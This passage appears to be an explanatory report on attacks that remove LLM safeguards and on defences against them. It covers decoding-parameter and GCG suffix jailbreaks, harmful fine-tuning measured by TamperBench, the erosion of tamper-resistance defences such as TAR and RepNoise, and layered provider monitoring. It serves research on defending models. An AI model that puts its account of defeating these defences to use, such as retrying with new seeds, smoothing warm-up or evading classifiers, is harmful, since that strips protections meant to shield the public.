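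Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, launched between April and June 2026, also reject any temperature, top-k or top-p value other than the default. This prevents the usual decoding-parameter attack, but an attacker can still request many answers at the default settings, which was enough to get harmful answers from Llama-2 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

The restrictions don't cover every model on the service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts changes to its sampling settings, since a note from November 2026 describes what happens when a customer makes them. But Anthropic does eventually retire older models. Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues had tested with prefills, was retired in June 2026.

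Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers as it writes them. These classifiers can stop an answer partway, like the checks that Zhang and colleagues proposed, although the release notes don't explain how they work. The notes include nothing about recovery training or constrained objectives, but they cover changes to the service rather than model training, so Anthropic may use either defence.

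*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 8 GB of training data and Google's up to 4 MB at a time. OpenAI screened the data, refused jobs with too many violations and could restrict accounts after repeated suspicious activity. The researchers also fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic retired that model from its own service in April 2026, and OpenAI's and Google's limits may have changed since the paper's report.

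### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

The ASR against one attack is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If an attacker can choose any attack A from a set S, the figure that matters is

worst-case ASR = max over A in S of ASR(A)

Testing another attack can raise this estimate but never lower it.

Adversarial suffixes are a good example. The standard search looks for a suffix s that makes a compliant opening o as probable as possible after the request x, by minimising

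−ln π(o | x, s)

This search raises *a*, the probability of an opening that isn't a refusal, but doesn't account for *b*, the probability that an answer with such an opening turns out harmful. Recovery training lowers *b*.

Suppose the search finds a suffix with a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, for an ASR of 4.5%. If another suffix had a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, its ASR would be 30%, but a search that scored only the opening would rank it lower. The 4.5% would then partly reflect a badly chosen target.

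The attack success rate of GCG, a standard method, against recovery-trained Llama-2 ranged from 1.6% in tests by Bach and colleagues to 34% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Since results vary this much even with the same method, it's hard to say how often an attack designed for these models would succeed.

The number of attempts also matters. If every answer carried the 0.24% risk estimated earlier for the decoding-parameter attack on the recovery-trained model, 1,000 answers to each request would give an ASR of about 91%. The real figure could be much lower, because some requests may be far riskier than others, but a test with few attempts per request can't rule out a high ASR.

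*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule from earlier research on adversarial attacks. Researchers should plot attack success against the number of attack steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase it, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Attacks with tuned settings

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, lets the attacker try many settings. The researchers ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided it didn't lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can make a model compliant but useless. One unrestricted search cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

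The benchmark covered nine attacks and 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, at least one attack produced an average StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. In smaller tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one with latent adversarial training. In Coalson and Hong's tests, six jailbreaks had an average attack success rate of only 2.1% against that method, so resisting jailbreaks evidently doesn't mean a model will resist tampering.

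TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, did best of the five, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. Again, none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on the instruction-tuned Llama and on Qwen. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, and the average harmfulness score under these attacks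 was still at least 0.70.

Several of these defences were meant for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried one with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of two defences against it, and the results improved:

| Defence | Model | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
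| A version of TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned defences again scored at least 0.82. A defence can therefore be useful against a small amount of harmful data but fail when the attacker chooses the amount. TamperBench didn't include recovery examples or defences that act during fine-tuning, such as the constrained objective.

### Why continued training wears defences down

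Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences meant to make a released model hard to fine-tune for harm. Some train the model to remain safe when its weights or activations shift by a limited amount. Others scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material, simulate a short attack during training, or are designed to make harmful training destroy the model's general ability. Each defence requires the developer to assume something about the attacker in advance.

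For defences that use limited shifts in the weights, the training loss has roughly the form

loss = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ + δ) + λ · C(θ)

Here θ is the released weights, δ is a change to them and r is the largest change the defence considers. L is high if the model becomes unsafe or unhelpful, and C is high if it loses general ability. A low loss means that the model behaves well within a distance r of the released weights, but not necessarily further away. If r were 1 and each attack step moved the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the attack would leave the protected region after 100 steps. The developer could make r larger, but the attacker could then take more steps.

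Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, once at each of three learning rates. They measured harmfulness at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs, the average StrongREJECT score was higher at the end of training than at release, with a mean increase of 0.372.

Counting all 72 as erosion is a strict standard, since the smallest rise was only 0.022. Comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final scores were between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences didn't delay the attack much.

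Results varied by defence and model. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate, with general ability measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at the end | 0.451 at release, 0.537 at the end |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at the end | 0.574 at release, 0.501 at the end |
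| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, 0.241 at the end | 0.455 at release, 0.255 at the end |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 at release, 0.378 at the end |

VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under changes to its weights, kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but it had reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack started. On Qwen3, the attack raised the VAA model's harmfulness but left the model with little general ability, which would also count as a partial success for the defence.

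Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once and used a single set of harmful examples. They deliberately kept the attack simple, changing only the learning rate and the length of training, so an attacker who studied a particular defence might do better.

The six defences didn't include recovery training or the constrained objective. The constrained objective is also used under different conditions, because a provider that runs the training can limit its length. Longer training could still be a problem, but only a direct test would show how serious it is.

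### Small changes that overturned earlier results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) had described TAR as the first method to withstand its rigorous tests.

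The re-examination used only fine-tuning attacks, as the original studies had, and began by repeating them with different random seeds. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

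The new tests of TAR used the version meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before an attack, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The original study had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack raised accuracy above 60% in at least one of five runs, close to the score of the model without TAR.

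The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they weren't wrong, but a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence holds against an attacker who can try again. If an attack works 30% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Changes to the training software and the learning-rate schedule also weakened the defences. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first training steps unstable, which damaged the model before it could learn. A smoother start avoided this damage and let the attack succeed consistently. The constrained objective also depended on training settings and was unreliable without warm-up. A provider can require its own settings, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control the settings others use.

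The way questions were presented could also make a defence look better than it was. An early TAR model scored near chance under the standard procedure, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version corrected this but was too cautious with harmless biology questions.

The original TAR study also averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which applied the same kind of training to the same data with different settings. A developer can use that average to judge the typical case, but an attacker needs only one of the 28 attacks to work.

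These results apply to RepNoise and TAR. They don't show that recovery training or the constrained objective would fail in the same way, but they are a good reason to retest both with different seeds, training software and settings.

### Attacks outside the usual tests

Tests can also miss whole types of attack. In February 2025, Kazdan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can target a model's behaviour beyond the opening tokens. A constraint that concentrates on the first five tokens might not stop such an attack, though the finding doesn't show how the constrained objective would perform.

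*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that need no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) also argues that tests limited to fine-tuning are incomplete for models that people run themselves.

### What is a partial defence worth?

Qi and colleagues note in the durability study that a defence can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can defeat it. They compare such defences to safes, which can be rated for withstanding an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A claim about a language model's defences could likewise specify the kinds of attack, the amount of harmful data and the number of training steps.

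The case for partial defences is strongest when nobody is trying to defeat them. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents won't search for settings that remove refusals, so ordinary tests predict the outcome better than they would for an attacker who adapts. On Llama-2, recovery training prevented most of the damage from harmless fine-tuning, which is useful even if a persistent attacker could defeat the defence.

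A defence can still make deliberate attacks more expensive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so lowering p from 0.8 to 0.1 would raise the average from 1.25 attempts to 10. On a commercial service, each attempt costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice. Kazdan and colleagues estimated that training on 10,000 examples through OpenAI could easily cost more than $1,000 at January 2025 prices. An attacker who has downloaded the weights pays only for computing time and has no provider watching, so the same reduction in p gives much less protection.

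A provider can also combine defences, for instance by screening the training data, constraining the fine-tuning and monitoring the answers. The probability that an attack gets past all three is

P(passes all) = P(passes screening) × P(beats the constraint, given that) × P(escapes monitoring, given both)

If an attack had a 0.1 chance of passing the screening, then a 0.2 chance of getting past the second layer and a 0.1 chance of getting past the third, only 0.2% of attacks would succeed. But an attacker who adapts will look for something that defeats several layers at once. If attacks that passed the screening had a 0.8 chance of getting past each of the other two layers, 6.4% of all attacks would succeed.

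Each layer has gaps. In tests by Kazdan and colleagues, OpenAI's service blocked a job with openly harmful data, but OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 60% of HEx-PHI requests as harmful. Monitoring can also stop harmless requests. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its newer systems refuse before writing anything, but only in three categories where it had measured few false alarms. Such refusals remained free in other categories, which suggests that false alarms are more common there or that Anthropic is less sure of the rate.

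Providers can also restrict or ban accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced a way for businesses that resell access to identify individual customers, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the whole business. This could make repeated attempts harder if the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

Recovery training could add to these layers by stopping some harmful answers that the classifiers miss. It would add less if both often fail on the same requests, and a disguised request that gets past a classifier may also get past the model's training. A provider would need to attack the whole system to measure how much recovery training adds.
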